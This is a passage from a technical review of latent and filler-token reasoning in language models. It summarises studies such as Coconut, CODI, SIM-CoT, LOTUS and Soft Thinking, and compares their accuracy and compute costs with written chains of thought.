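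Pfau and colleagues then showed that a transformer can learn to use dots. They trained a four-layer model to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits add up, position by position, to numbers ending in zero. For example, (2,7), (3,1) and (5,2) qualify because both sums are 10. A list of 12 items has 220 such triples to check. Each dot can add up one of the 66 pairs of items, and a later layer can check whether a third item completes the pair, so the model only has to detect a match at the answer position. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without them, it failed on longer lists even after five times as many training steps.

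The model learned to use the dots only because its training also included written solutions that split into independent sums. When each step in the training examples depended on the result of an earlier one, as in most human reasoning, the model didn't learn to use the dots.

Dots work for this task because each pair can be processed independently. In a 32-layer model, a thousand dots add a thousand columns of computation, but information can pass from one column to another only by moving up a layer, so the longest sequence of dependent steps is still 32 layers. This is true even if the model writes the dots itself, one after another, because the next token is always known to be a dot and the software could have run all the passes at once. Pfau and colleagues prove that even a polynomial number of filler tokens leaves a transformer within TC⁰.

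Newer models benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports Greenblatt's finding that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts. In the paper's own tests, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. With its written reasoning turned off, Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, improved from 31% to 46% on the equations.

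Brauer and colleagues also examined where the intermediate values of the equations appear in DeepSeek V3. Without filler, the values form one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 filler dots, they form in the same order of layers but are spread across the dots. When the model writes out its steps, each value forms just before the model writes it. The dots seem to give an ordinary single pass more room, as the theory predicts.

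Extra computation may not explain every gain from filler tokens. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 frontier models and found improvements of up to 13 percentage points, but these depended heavily on the filler, the task and the prompt. When one Qwen3 model multiplied four-digit numbers, the fillers that reduced performance most with no examples in the prompt improved it most with ten. In one setting, the gain survived when the researchers stopped the filler positions from attending to the question, so those positions can't have been processing the problem. Even with the best fillers tested, models did worse than with a normal chain of thought.

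Filler has not helped on problems that are known to be sequential. He and colleagues gave open Qwen3 models a version of the card task written in words. With its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 62% of the four-instruction problems correctly. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler of the same length, no model got more than 3% right. Such a model should have enough depth to handle four instructions, so the low scores probably reflect what it had learned to do in one pass.

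Written steps can also help with questions that need only recall. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash simple factual questions and replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times. Accuracy on one set rose from 20.6%, with reasoning turned off, to 26.2%. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so length mattered, but the benefit on this set peaked at about 2,048 tokens and never matched that of real reasoning. Giving the model a short list of related facts from its own chain of thought recovered most of the remaining gain. For these questions, words seem to serve as memory cues, a role that neither the bit count nor the depth theorems capture.

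### What "more efficient" can mean

A new medium could save steps, computation, memory or training data, but saving one can mean using more of another. Yu and colleagues give three reasons why text is inefficient: some words serve only grammar and coherence, the model has to convert its state into a token at every step, and each token requires a full forward pass. The third reason applies equally to a method that feeds back one hidden state per pass.

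Converting a model's internal state into a token takes fairly little computation. In Llama-3-8B, scoring every token in the vocabulary takes about 4,096 × 128,000, or 524 million, multiplications. That is about 7% of the work in a forward pass, not counting attention over earlier positions, so most of any saving would have to come from running fewer passes. Reasoning text probably contains a lot of padding that could be removed, but He et al. prove that a growing chain of dependent steps can't shrink to a constant number of tokens or latent steps without losing accuracy.

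A method can also save time without saving computation. A thousand dots supplied with the question require roughly as much arithmetic as a thousand tokens the model writes, but the model can process the dots together and finish much sooner. Memory use depends mainly on the number of positions in the cache, so a vector that replaces one token saves no memory unless it makes other tokens unnecessary. Wang and colleagues' model comes close to standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, but their method runs some of the training text through the network two or three times, so it saves less computation than training data.

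Many studies of latent reasoning count only the latent steps. *Dynamic K-Head* (2026) gives an example from a set of school mathematics problems, in which a model took a single latent step and then wrote 28 tokens of text, including three lines of calculation. With two special tokens to mark the start and end of the latent phase, the total was 31. *Dynamic K-Head* therefore measures cost as

C = K + T_special + T_text

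where K is the number of latent steps and the other terms count special and ordinary tokens. This is fairer, but it still gives a latent step the same price as a token, which is reasonable only if each takes one pass through the same layers. Writing out 42 + 20 − 15 took eleven tokens, or 352 layers in a 32-layer model. A model that ran its 32 layers twelve times before writing 47 would save ten tokens and use 384.

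## Replacing written steps with hidden states

Much current work on latent reasoning goes back to Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Its training procedure came from an earlier method that taught models to leave out their written steps altogether.

### Teaching a model to skip its steps

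Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, began with a model that had learned to write out its working, then deleted the working a little at a time. For 12 × 34, the full training text contains the partial products 48 and 360, followed by the answer 408. Training first removes the opening token of the working, and the model practises producing everything that is left. Then it removes the next token, and so on, until the model goes straight from the question to the answer. With question x, answer y and m tokens of working z, of which the first s are gone, the loss is

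−log P(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x)

With gradual deletion, the model therefore learns only from the text that remains. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used a more complicated signal, training one network to predict the hidden states of another that wrote out its steps. That approach reached 10% accuracy on five-digit multiplication, compared with 95% for gradual deletion.

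With gradual deletion, GPT-2 Small, a model of about 120 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. The written working for this task typically takes 246 tokens. The same model got every problem wrong when trained on answers alone. The model trained with gradual deletion ran 11 times as fast as one that wrote out its steps, although it still needed a forward pass for each digit of the answer.

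Word problems were harder. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, the larger model, Mistral 7B, solved 68% when it wrote its steps, 51% after learning to skip them, and 38% when trained only on answers. Phi-3 3.8B solved 74%, 31% and 28% respectively, so it lost nearly all the benefit of written steps when it learned to skip them. One likely reason is limited computational depth, because the model has to work out the whole solution in far fewer forward passes.

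### How Coconut works

Coconut removes written steps gradually too, but gives the model extra passes in their place. In latent mode, the next input is the last hidden state h_t and not the vector e(x_{t+1}) of a newly written token. Hao and colleagues call such an input a continuous thought. One special marker opens latent mode directly after the question, and another closes it. If the opening marker stands at position i, the inputs up to a later position t are

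e(x_1), …, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, …, h_{t−1}

A hidden state can replace a token's embedding because both are vectors of the same length, and the network's final normalisation keeps the hidden state from being too large. The model could learn when to leave latent mode using a small classifier, but a fixed number of latent thoughts worked about as well, so Hao and colleagues mostly used that.

Suppose the training text for 42 + 20 − 15 has two steps, "42 + 20 = 62" and "62 − 15 = 47", followed by the answer. In the initial stage, the model learns to write all of it. In the next stage, c continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model writes the second step and the answer. In the stage after that, 2c thoughts replace both steps, and the model writes only the answer. The main experiments used one or two for c. With three, training became unstable.

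The loss covers only the remaining text. Since the thoughts are differentiable, a mistake in predicting "62 − 15 = 47" also adjusts the vector that replaced "42 + 20 = 62". Training adjusts this vector to help the model predict what comes next, whether or not the vector encodes 62. Hao and colleagues conclude that a model could learn representations of reasoning steps that are more effective than language.

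### Where Coconut won and lost

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2 with three tasks. For GSM8K, they trained on about 386,000 problems whose written steps are bare calculations. For example, the steps for working out how much a man pays each year to have his grass cut are 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. The other two tasks, ProntoQA and ProsQA, are logic puzzles about invented categories. A ProsQA puzzle might include the facts that Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, scattered among many irrelevant ones. The model must then decide whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus.

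The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens and thoughts in brackets.

| Training method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Same stages, but nothing replaces the deleted steps | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
| Continuous thoughts without the stages | 14.4% (8.2) | 52.4% (9.0) | 76.1% (14.2) |
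| Answers only | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |

On GSM8K, Coconut scored almost nine points lower than written steps, though it took 0.09 seconds per problem instead of 0.26. On ProsQA, it scored nearly twenty points higher with less than a third of the steps. Nearly all of the gain on ProsQA came from gradually deleting the text rather than from the continuous thoughts. A model that went through the same stages without continuous thoughts scored 95.5%, and Deng and colleagues' method scored 98.2%.

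The thoughts did help on GSM8K, raising accuracy from 21.6% to 34.1%. But Deng and colleagues had already reached 30.0% on it by removing the written reasoning token by token, instead of in whole steps, and putting nothing in its place.

The benefit also shrank in larger models. Compared with answering directly, Coconut raised accuracy on GSM8K from 26.0% to 31.7% for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 42.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3 8B. Hao and colleagues suggest that switching to latent reasoning is harder for larger models because they have had so much pretraining on language.

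### More direct teaching signals

In Coconut, the training signal for the hidden states comes only from the text that follows them, and by the last stage that text is just the answer. Two later methods use the written steps more directly.

CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, drops the stages and trains one network on two tasks at once. In the teacher task, the network reads the question and the correct written steps. In the student task, it sees only the question and produces six continuous thoughts. Both then reach the phrase "The answer is:". At the colon, training compares the two hidden states h in each of the M layers:

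loss = (1/M) Σ_l |h_teacher,l − h_student,l|

This term changes only the student's state, pushing it towards the teacher's. Two other terms train the network to write the steps and to give the right answer. The thoughts are therefore trained using the answer and the effect that reading the whole written solution has on a single position. Shen and colleagues leave out the last written step because the teacher's state could otherwise contain an answer copied from it and little of the reasoning.

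GPT-2 solved 43.7% of GSM8K problems with CODI and 44.1% with written steps, but CODI ran about 2.7 times as fast. The accuracy gap was larger on Llama 3.2 1B, which solved 55.6% with CODI and 61.6% with written steps.

In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied why Coconut becomes unstable when it uses more thoughts. In their tests, accuracy generally rose up to four thoughts, then collapsed to 12.5% with five. The failed model's thoughts were nearly identical. When the researchers passed them through the layer that normally scores tokens, they got mostly numbers and hardly any operators such as plus and minus. For 42 + 20 − 15, such a model might carry forward the three numbers but lose whether to add or subtract them.

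SIM-CoT's remedy is a second network, used only in training. This auxiliary decoder receives the k-th thought z_k and has to write out the k-th step of the solution, which adds the loss

−Σ_k log p(step k | z_k)

Each thought now has its own written step as a training target. Adding these targets raised Coconut's GSM8K accuracy on GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%, two points above written steps. It used 12.2 tokens and thoughts per problem, compared with 27.6 tokens for written steps. CODI, which already had a better training signal, gained only 0.6 points on GPT-2 and between 1.5 and 3.4 points on Llama models from 1B to 8B.

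### Do the models use their latent steps?

A model that answers correctly after latent steps may not have used them. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K and ProsQA. It counts Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised because neither specifies what each latent step should contain. The strongly supervised methods are SIM-CoT, applied on top of CODI, and CoLaR, which trains each latent step to match the average of the vectors for several consecutive tokens in the written solution (five in these tests).

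One test varied the number of latent steps after training. On ProsQA, the accuracy of every method except CoLaR hardly changed, even at zero steps. On GSM8K, more steps generally helped, but the Llama model with CODI still solved around 30% of the problems with none. CoLaR's accuracy fell to nearly zero on GSM8K and to about the level of guessing on ProsQA.

Another test left the steps in place and, just before the answer, added random noise much larger than the latent vector itself. For the written baseline, the noise went into the last token before the answer. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B:

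| Method | Supervision | GSM8K | With noise | ProsQA | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Weak | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | Weak | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| CoLaR | Strong | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| Written steps | – | 61.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

Cui and colleagues call this shortcut behaviour, meaning that the model gets the answer from the question without going through the latent steps. On ProsQA the evidence is strong, and it fits the earlier finding that deleting the steps works as well as replacing them. On GSM8K the shortcut looks more ordinary. Shen and colleagues' version of the same Llama model solved 30.9% after training on answers alone, so the half of CODI's score that survives is roughly what the model can achieve without any steps. The other half seems to depend on the latent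 steps.

The last row is less informative than it looks. The noise was applied to only one token, and the rest of the written solution remained available, so the fall to zero suggests that the noise disrupted the writing of the answer as well as the reasoning.

Better training can remove the shortcut. Cui and colleagues retrained Coconut on ProsQA with two changes. Later stages reused examples from earlier ones, and early stages taught only the next step, so the model did not see the final answer each time. The retrained model's accuracy was 93.6% without noise and 4.4% with it. Either change alone left most of the shortcut in place.

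Cui and colleagues also tested a claim by Hao and colleagues that continuous thoughts can explore several lines of reasoning at once, as in a breadth-first search, which looks at every option at one depth before going deeper. They tested it with GPT-2 on GSM8K, where Coconut took the fewest shortcuts, and reused earlier examples in training, which also raised Coconut's accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%. They let the model take some latent steps, then had it write the rest of the solution 100 times with random sampling, and counted the different continuations. For comparison, they sampled continuations after the same number of fixed written steps.

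After one latent step, the model produced an average of 18.8 different next steps, compared with 3.7 after one written step. The number rose slightly to 20.4 after two latent steps and fell to 15.8 after five. A true breadth-first search would have kept accumulating options, so Cui and colleagues conclude that the model discards some of them early. Having more options didn't help the model choose correctly. After five latent steps, at least one of the 100 attempts was right on 69% of problems, but the most common answer was right on only 39%. With written steps, both figures were 44%.

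Varied continuations are also weak evidence of exploration. A latent step that recorded its result poorly would produce them too, because the model would be uncertain how to continue, whereas the written baseline continued from one definite step.

Cui and colleagues see a trade-off in which strong supervision prevents shortcuts and weak supervision keeps more possibilities open. The evidence is fairly good for the first claim but weaker for the second. On GPT-2, the strongly supervised CoLaR produced far fewer distinct answers than the other methods (3.2 on average, against 13 to 16), but on Llama it produced more than the weakly supervised CODI. CoLaR was also by far the least accurate method on GSM8K, so relying on latent steps doesn't guarantee that the steps are good.

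### Larger models and harder problems

The clearest savings in computation are on GPT-2, where CODI and SIM-CoT roughly matched written steps on GSM8K with fewer passes. They have fallen behind in larger models. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that CODI with SIM-CoT was level with written steps on GPT-2, 2.3 points behind on Llama 3.2 1B and 9.2 points behind on the 3B version. It also states that no earlier latent method had matched written reasoning in models above 1B.

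Their own method, LOTUS, nearly matches written steps in a 3B model. It reserves 150 positions for latent reasoning, runs the whole model over all of them six times, and trains each position to predict one token of the written solution. LOTUS solved 70.0% of GSM8K, or 70.6% with CODI's loss added, compared with 71.5% for written steps. It scored slightly higher than written steps on average across three related sets of arithmetic problems.

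LOTUS uses more compute than the written reasoning it matches. It processes 150 positions six times, or 900 in total, while a written solution on this test has a median of 24 tokens by Deng and colleagues' count. LOTUS therefore does over thirty times as much arithmetic while it reasons. Its latent phase is still faster, taking 133 milliseconds per problem compared with 339 for writing, because a graphics processor can handle the 150 positions at the same time. Fan and colleagues measured speed with one problem at a time, which leaves much of the processor idle. A company serving many users at once would have less spare capacity, and probably a smaller speed-up.

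GSM8K is also an easy test for reasoning models, which train on competition mathematics. Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026) tried harder problems, including the MATH500 set, in *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*. Their method adds a small component that predicts how the input vector would move from one token of a written solution to the next. The model makes a few of these moves, or latent steps, without landing on actual tokens, then goes back to writing. With a combined limit of 512 latent steps and tokens, a 1.7B-parameter Qwen3 model solved over 40% of MATH500 after ten latent steps, while the same model trained on written solutions solved almost none.

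The written model scored badly because the step limit cut off its solutions. Its correct solutions had a median length of about 2,000 tokens, compared with roughly 350 steps for the latent method. When both could use up to 4,096 steps, written reasoning matched the latent method and often beat it. The latent method's advantage under tight limits persisted in 4B and 8B Qwen3 models, which makes this the largest and hardest equal-step comparison among these methods. Still, most of the latent method's 350 steps were text, and the written model had not been trained to be brief. No continuous-thought method appears to have matched written reasoning at equal compute on problems this hard when the limit was long enough for the written solution to finish.

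### Compression or discovery?

All of these methods learned from written solutions. GPT-4, which had itself learned from human text, generated many of the GSM8K solutions. Coconut has to predict the remaining written steps, CODI has to reproduce the effect of reading the steps, and SIM-CoT has to make each step recoverable from a vector. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI's training as encouraging the latent steps to inherit the stepwise structure of the written ones. Success at these tasks shows that a network can carry out a known procedure in fewer or faster steps. This compression is useful, but it does not establish Silver and Sutton's claim that a system could discover a better way to think.

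Hao and colleagues tested whether a model could discover for itself how to use continuous thoughts. They skipped the stages and trained it only on questions and answers, leaving it free to use the thoughts in any way that helped. It scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly worse than a model without continuous thoughts, and scored close to chance on ProntoQA. They write that the model "still needs guidance to learn latent reasoning".

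Fan and colleagues found contrary evidence when they trained LOTUS without the written steps, using only the final answer to teach the latent positions. It still solved 63.3% of GSM8K, compared with 70.0% when trained with the written steps and 38.3% for the same 3B model trained to answer directly. So a model can learn to make good use of latent computation without copying a solution step by step, at least if the design allows enough of that computation. It is unclear how LOTUS solves the problems. The model had already learned from a great deal of human text, and it may have been carrying out familiar methods of arithmetic in the latent positions. Engineers had also decided in advance that it would use those positions.

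The GSM8K comparisons are weaker evidence about human language than they seem, because the written steps are mostly equations. Fan and colleagues also trained the 3B model on solutions in full sentences. It solved 68.4% of the problems and spent 964 milliseconds reasoning on each, compared with 71.5% and 339 milliseconds when it wrote only calculations. LOTUS, which was trained on the calculations, took 133 milliseconds. About three quarters of the total time saved came from replacing English sentences with mathematical notation, which people can still read.

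## Whether one vector can hold several lines of reasoning

Most arguments for continuous thoughts concern saving steps. Hao and colleagues also suggested that a vector might hold several candidate next steps at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one. Researchers call this superposition, a term from quantum mechanics.

### Searching a small graph

A directed graph is a set of points, called nodes, with one-way links between them, called edges. Take a graph with seven nodes and these edges:

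S→A, S→B, A→C, B→C, B→D, D→T, U→A

The task is to decide which of T and U a traveller starting at S can reach. The answer is T, which the traveller can reach through B and D. No edge leads to U.

A model that writes one node at a time must first choose between A and B, and nothing about the two edges shows which is better. If it chooses A, it goes on to C, reaches a dead end, and has to return to S and try B. From B it may go to C again before it tries D. The chain has three steps if the model guesses right both times, and more than twice as many if it guesses wrong both times.

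Now give each node its own vector of length 1, with all the vectors at right angles, so that the product of any two different ones is zero. A continuous thought can then be the sum of the vectors for every node reached so far, scaled back to length 1:

| Step | New nodes | Thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | S |
| 1 | A, B | (S + A + B) / √3 |
| 2 | C, D | (S + A + B + C + D) / √5 |
| 3 | T | (S + A + B + C + D + T) / √6 |

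To get from step 1 to step 2, the model compares its thought with the starting node of every edge. The thought contains S, A and B, so five of the seven edges match, and the model adds the nodes they lead to. It can't follow D→T until the next step, when D is in the thought. After step 3, the thought's dot product is 1/√6 (about 0.41) with T's vector and 0 with U's, so the model answers T. This is a breadth-first search that advances every branch at the same time.

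Recording which of 1,000 nodes a search has reached can take up to 1,000 bits, or about 60 tokens at 17 bits each. A sufficiently wide vector can pass on all of this information in one step.

### What the theorem proves

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove that a two-layer transformer can carry out this search on any directed graph up to a chosen size. The prompt lists each edge as a source node, a target node and an edge marker, then gives the two candidates and the node where the search starts.

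In the first layer, attention copies the two nodes of each edge into separate parts of the vector at that edge's marker. In the second layer, the current thought is the query and the edges' starting nodes are the keys, so attention picks out edges that start at nodes in the thought and adds their end nodes to it. A small network then deletes any node whose weight is below a threshold and makes the other weights equal. Without this correction, C would get more weight than D at step 2, because two edges lead to C and only one leads to D. At the end, an answer marker checks which candidate is more strongly present in the last thought.

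The number of thoughts needed is the graph's diameter, which is the length of the shortest route between the two nodes farthest apart. In the example, it is three. In the best known result for written steps, from Merrill and Sabharwal, a model needs on the order of n² tokens for a graph of n nodes. A graph with 1,000 nodes and a diameter of 10 would therefore take ten thoughts, compared with roughly a million tokens.

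The real gap may be much smaller. Nobody has proved that text needs n² steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave that question to future work. A written chain can also search breadth-first by listing each node when it first reaches it, which in the example gives A, B, C, D, T. The list has at most one entry per node, plus whatever the model must write to keep track of its place. If a transformer needs few extra tokens for that, the gap is closer to ten thoughts versus a thousand tokens.

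The proof also assumes very wide vectors. Every token in the vocabulary needs a direction at right angles to all the others, and a vector of n numbers allows only n such directions. The construction uses three separate sets of these directions, so a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would need vectors of at least 384,000 numbers, compared with 7,168 in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. Zhu and colleagues point out that directions at nearly right angles would allow narrower vectors, but then the nodes interfere with one another a little. This interference matters more as the search grows. With 1,000 nodes in the thought, the dot product of the thought with each node's vector is only about 0.03, so a small error could hide a node or add a false one.

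### Can training find this solution?

To see whether training leads to such a search, Zhu and colleagues trained two-layer models from scratch on ProsQA puzzles that need three or four steps, with a single token for each node. Coconut solved nearly all of them. Models that wrote their steps and models that answered immediately both solved about 75%, while guessing would solve 50%. A 12-layer model that wrote its steps solved 83%.

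The trained models looked much like the construction. At the first step, the second layer gave edges from reachable nodes an average attention score of 2.12, and other edges 0.04. By the fourth step, the score was 2.23 for edges on the correct path and only 0.29 for reachable edges in general, so attention had become concentrated on the correct path. The models learned to keep other branches open without being explicitly trained to do so, from examples that showed only the correct path.

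Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, offer a proof of why this happens, for a simplified model. They assume that the first layer already copies the edges correctly and that earlier training stages have produced an even superposition. They also replace softmax attention with a linear version and reduce the second layer to one adjustable number, μ, which sets how strongly the thought responds to matching edges. Training changes it at a rate proportional to

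d − F(μ)

where d is the number of edges from reached nodes into the next node on the demonstrated path, and F(μ) is the average of that number over the model's current predictions. F rises as μ rises.

In the example, the thought at step 1 contains S, A and B, and the demonstrated path goes to D next. One edge leads from those nodes to D, so d is 1, and two edges lead to C. If training used only this graph, with the node names reshuffled, F would start at about 0.7, so μ would grow until it reached about 1.15, where F is 1. The model would then give C roughly twice the probability of D. If μ kept growing, D would lose nearly all its probability to C, which is a dead end.

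This limit exists only if some other node has more incoming edges than the correct one; otherwise μ grows forever. It also grows forever if training rewards the model for predicting any reachable node. Yet the two-layer models in *Reasoning by Superposition* that learned from randomly chosen nodes at the edge of the search still solved nearly every puzzle and explored in a similar way. A bounded μ may make the search more even, but it doesn't seem necessary for the search to work, since any positive μ is enough for the simplified model to add every newly reachable node to its thought.

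The comparison with written steps has weaknesses too. The text model learned only from correct paths, so it never saw backtracking or a search written out level by level. The comparison also lacked a two-layer control model that went through Coconut's training stages without continuous thoughts. In GPT-2, such a control achieved nearly all of Coconut's advantage on ProsQA.

### Patterns that do not drive the answer

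Hao and colleagues looked for parallel search in a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut. They made it return to text after one or two thoughts on a ProsQA puzzle, gave it the word "Every", and calculated the probability of each category it might name next. After the first thought, the model spread its probability over several candidates, and after the second it favoured those that led to the target. They interpreted this as a breadth-first search that gradually narrowed.

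Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, repeated the test with suitable controls. One control went through Coconut's training stages but received learned thought tokens in place of its own hidden states, so its top layer could not pass anything back to the first. It showed the same narrowing pattern. Another kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages, and the pattern reversed, with less probability on the right categories as the search went deeper. The pattern therefore depends on the order of training and doesn't require continuous thoughts. GPT-2 could still be searching several branches within a single pass, using its 12 layers.

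A vector can contain a pattern that has no effect on the answer. In the graph example, the prompt lists S→A and S→B, so any hidden state computed from the prompt may contain A and B. A probe could therefore find both nodes in the thought even if no later layer used them. The position that produces the answer can also attend to the prompt directly.

To find out what the models use, Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts at test time, as Cui and colleagues had done. They used separately trained models for ProsQA and GSM8K.

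| Model | ProsQA | Thoughts removed | GSM8K | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Learned thought tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Without its continuous thoughts, Coconut again did just as well on ProsQA, where the case for parallel search had seemed strongest, but it lost most of its accuracy on GSM8K. The model trained with mixed stages did better on GSM8K without them, perhaps because it had been trained throughout to write out the steps and went back to doing so.

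A model might use its thoughts when it has them and find another route when it doesn't, so Aswal and colleagues also swapped internal states between problems. They ran the model on one problem, then on a second with a different answer, and copied states from the first run into the second. The effect of a copied state is

1 − KL(first run ‖ second run with copied state) / KL(first run ‖ second run)

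where KL measures how far apart the predicted answers are. A value of 1 means that the copied state fully restores the first run's output, and 0 means that it does nothing. On ProsQA, the thoughts scored about zero in every model, while states from the prompt had a strong effect. On GSM8K, copying all the thoughts together restored more of the output than copying any other set of positions, for both Coconut and CODI.

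In a third test, Aswal and colleagues identified the directions within each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive, then deleted or amplified them. Deleting these directions on ProsQA left accuracy unchanged. Strongly amplifying them changed Coconut's answers far more often than amplifying random directions did, so the thoughts could still influence the answer when altered enough. The researchers conclude that models can use latent thoughts to varying degrees. In normal operation on ProsQA, Coconut used them very little.

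The thoughts on ProsQA also hardly changed from step to step, whereas a search like the one in the graph example would add new nodes each time. Copying the previous thought predicted the next one about as well as any rule Aswal and colleagues could fit, though the thoughts changed more within the sensitive directions.

These results don't contradict the findings from two-layer models. A 12-layer model may solve a short puzzle in one pass, while a two-layer model can do much less computation per pass and is more likely to rely on feedback. But the evidence that the two-layer models search comes from attention scores and from the similarity between thoughts and node vectors. The same kinds of evidence proved misleading in GPT-2, so the two-layer models still need the same causal tests.

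### Blending ordinary tokens

Another way to hold several steps in one vector requires no training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, let a model calculate its usual probabilities for the next token, but do not pick one. The next input is the average of the token vectors, weighted by those probabilities:

next input = Σ_k p(k) e(k)

If a model at S gave A a probability of 60% and B 40%, its next input would be 0.6 e(A) + 0.4 e(B). The software drops very unlikely tokens before computing this mixture. It also ends the reasoning early once the model has been confident for several steps in a row, because a long series of unfamiliar inputs can make the model repeat itself. The model then writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

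Zhang and colleagues justify the method as an approximation to trying every chain of thought at once. To find the exact probability of an answer y to a question x, one would add up the results for every possible first token t, and so on for each later token. They replace the sum with a single calculation on the average:

Σ_t p(t | x) p(y | x, t) ≈ p(y | x, average of t)

The two sides are equal if the model's output changes linearly between one token and another. Transformers are highly nonlinear, and pretraining doesn't teach them to treat a point halfway between two words as "either of these". *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which trains models to use such blends, links the blends' limited expressive power to a collapse in which the reasoning degrades or repeats.

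The reported gains were modest. Across three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions, the accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ-32B rose from 83.8% to 86.3%, and its correct solutions became 11.6% shorter. Nearly two thirds of the accuracy gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. About two thirds of the reduction in length also appeared without blending, when the model wrote the most likely token each time.

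Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, reached a less favourable result with Zhang and colleagues' software. These are average scores on eight sets of mathematics, science and programming problems:

| Model | Sampled tokens | Most likely tokens | Blends | Blends with randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50% | 71.57% | 72.13% | 79.55% |
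| QwQ-32B | 82.35% | 82.64% | 80.06% | 83.04% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99% | 76.85% | 79.21% | 83.41% |

Plain blends did worse than ordinary sampling in all three models. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B scored 76.7% with blends, compared with 83.3% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a difference of two problems. Different settings, such as the rule for stopping early, may explain some of the disagreement.

Wu and colleagues tested what the model did with a blend by running each of nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B three times, once with the full blend, once with only its most likely token, and once with only its second most likely token. The predictions from the blend were almost identical to those from the most likely token and usually very different from those from the second.

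That result is trivial when one token has nearly all the probability. Wu and colleagues therefore also chose points where the two leading tokens would take the reasoning in different directions, and set their weights to 60% and 40% by hand. They then decoded each layer's hidden state into words. Both continuations were present in the first two or three layers, but the first continuation gradually took over in the later ones. The model seems to discard one possibility before the forward pass ends.

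This produces a feedback loop. Each blend leads to the same prediction as its top token would alone, so the model ends up close to the chain it would have written by always choosing the most likely token. Such chains are often repetitive and of lower quality.

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to add randomness before blending. They draw a random number g_i from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side) for each token i, and replace its probability p_i with the weight

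w_i = exp((g_i + log p_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((g_j + log p_j) / τ)

Across draws, each token then gets the largest weight as often as ordinary sampling would choose it. A lower τ brings the blend closer to a single token. With τ at 0.5, the blends scored 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than ordinary sampling, so most of their improvement over plain blends comes from restoring the randomness of sampling. The small remaining gain may come from the extra information in a blend, but it is not evidence that the model follows several lines of reasoning. Wu and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning alone could teach current models to do so.

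### Training a model on blends

A blend also causes a problem for reinforcement learning, which needs varied attempts to favour the better ones. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) points out that a plain blend is deterministic, so the same question always leads to the same chain. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, solve this by adding random noise about a third as large as a typical token vector to each blended vector. Because they know the noise distribution, they can calculate how likely each noisy vector was and make the vectors in successful attempts more likely. The method needs no written solutions and can train chains of hundreds of steps, where Coconut was limited to six.

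Butt and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8B parameters in three ways: on ordinary tokens, on noisy blends of tokens, and on "fuzzy" tokens, which are practically single tokens with the same noise. After training on GSM8K, a 3B Llama model solved 75.9% of the test problems with ordinary-token training and 77.2% with blend training. The difference was larger when the model had 32 attempts at each problem. At least one attempt succeeded on 94.1% of problems after ordinary-token training and 97.9% after blend training. Before this training, the model had already reached 96.8%, so training on blends mostly preserved a variety of approaches that ordinary training reduced. On the harder MATH problems, the same base model did better on a single attempt after training with ordinary tokens (49.1%, against 44.5% with blends).

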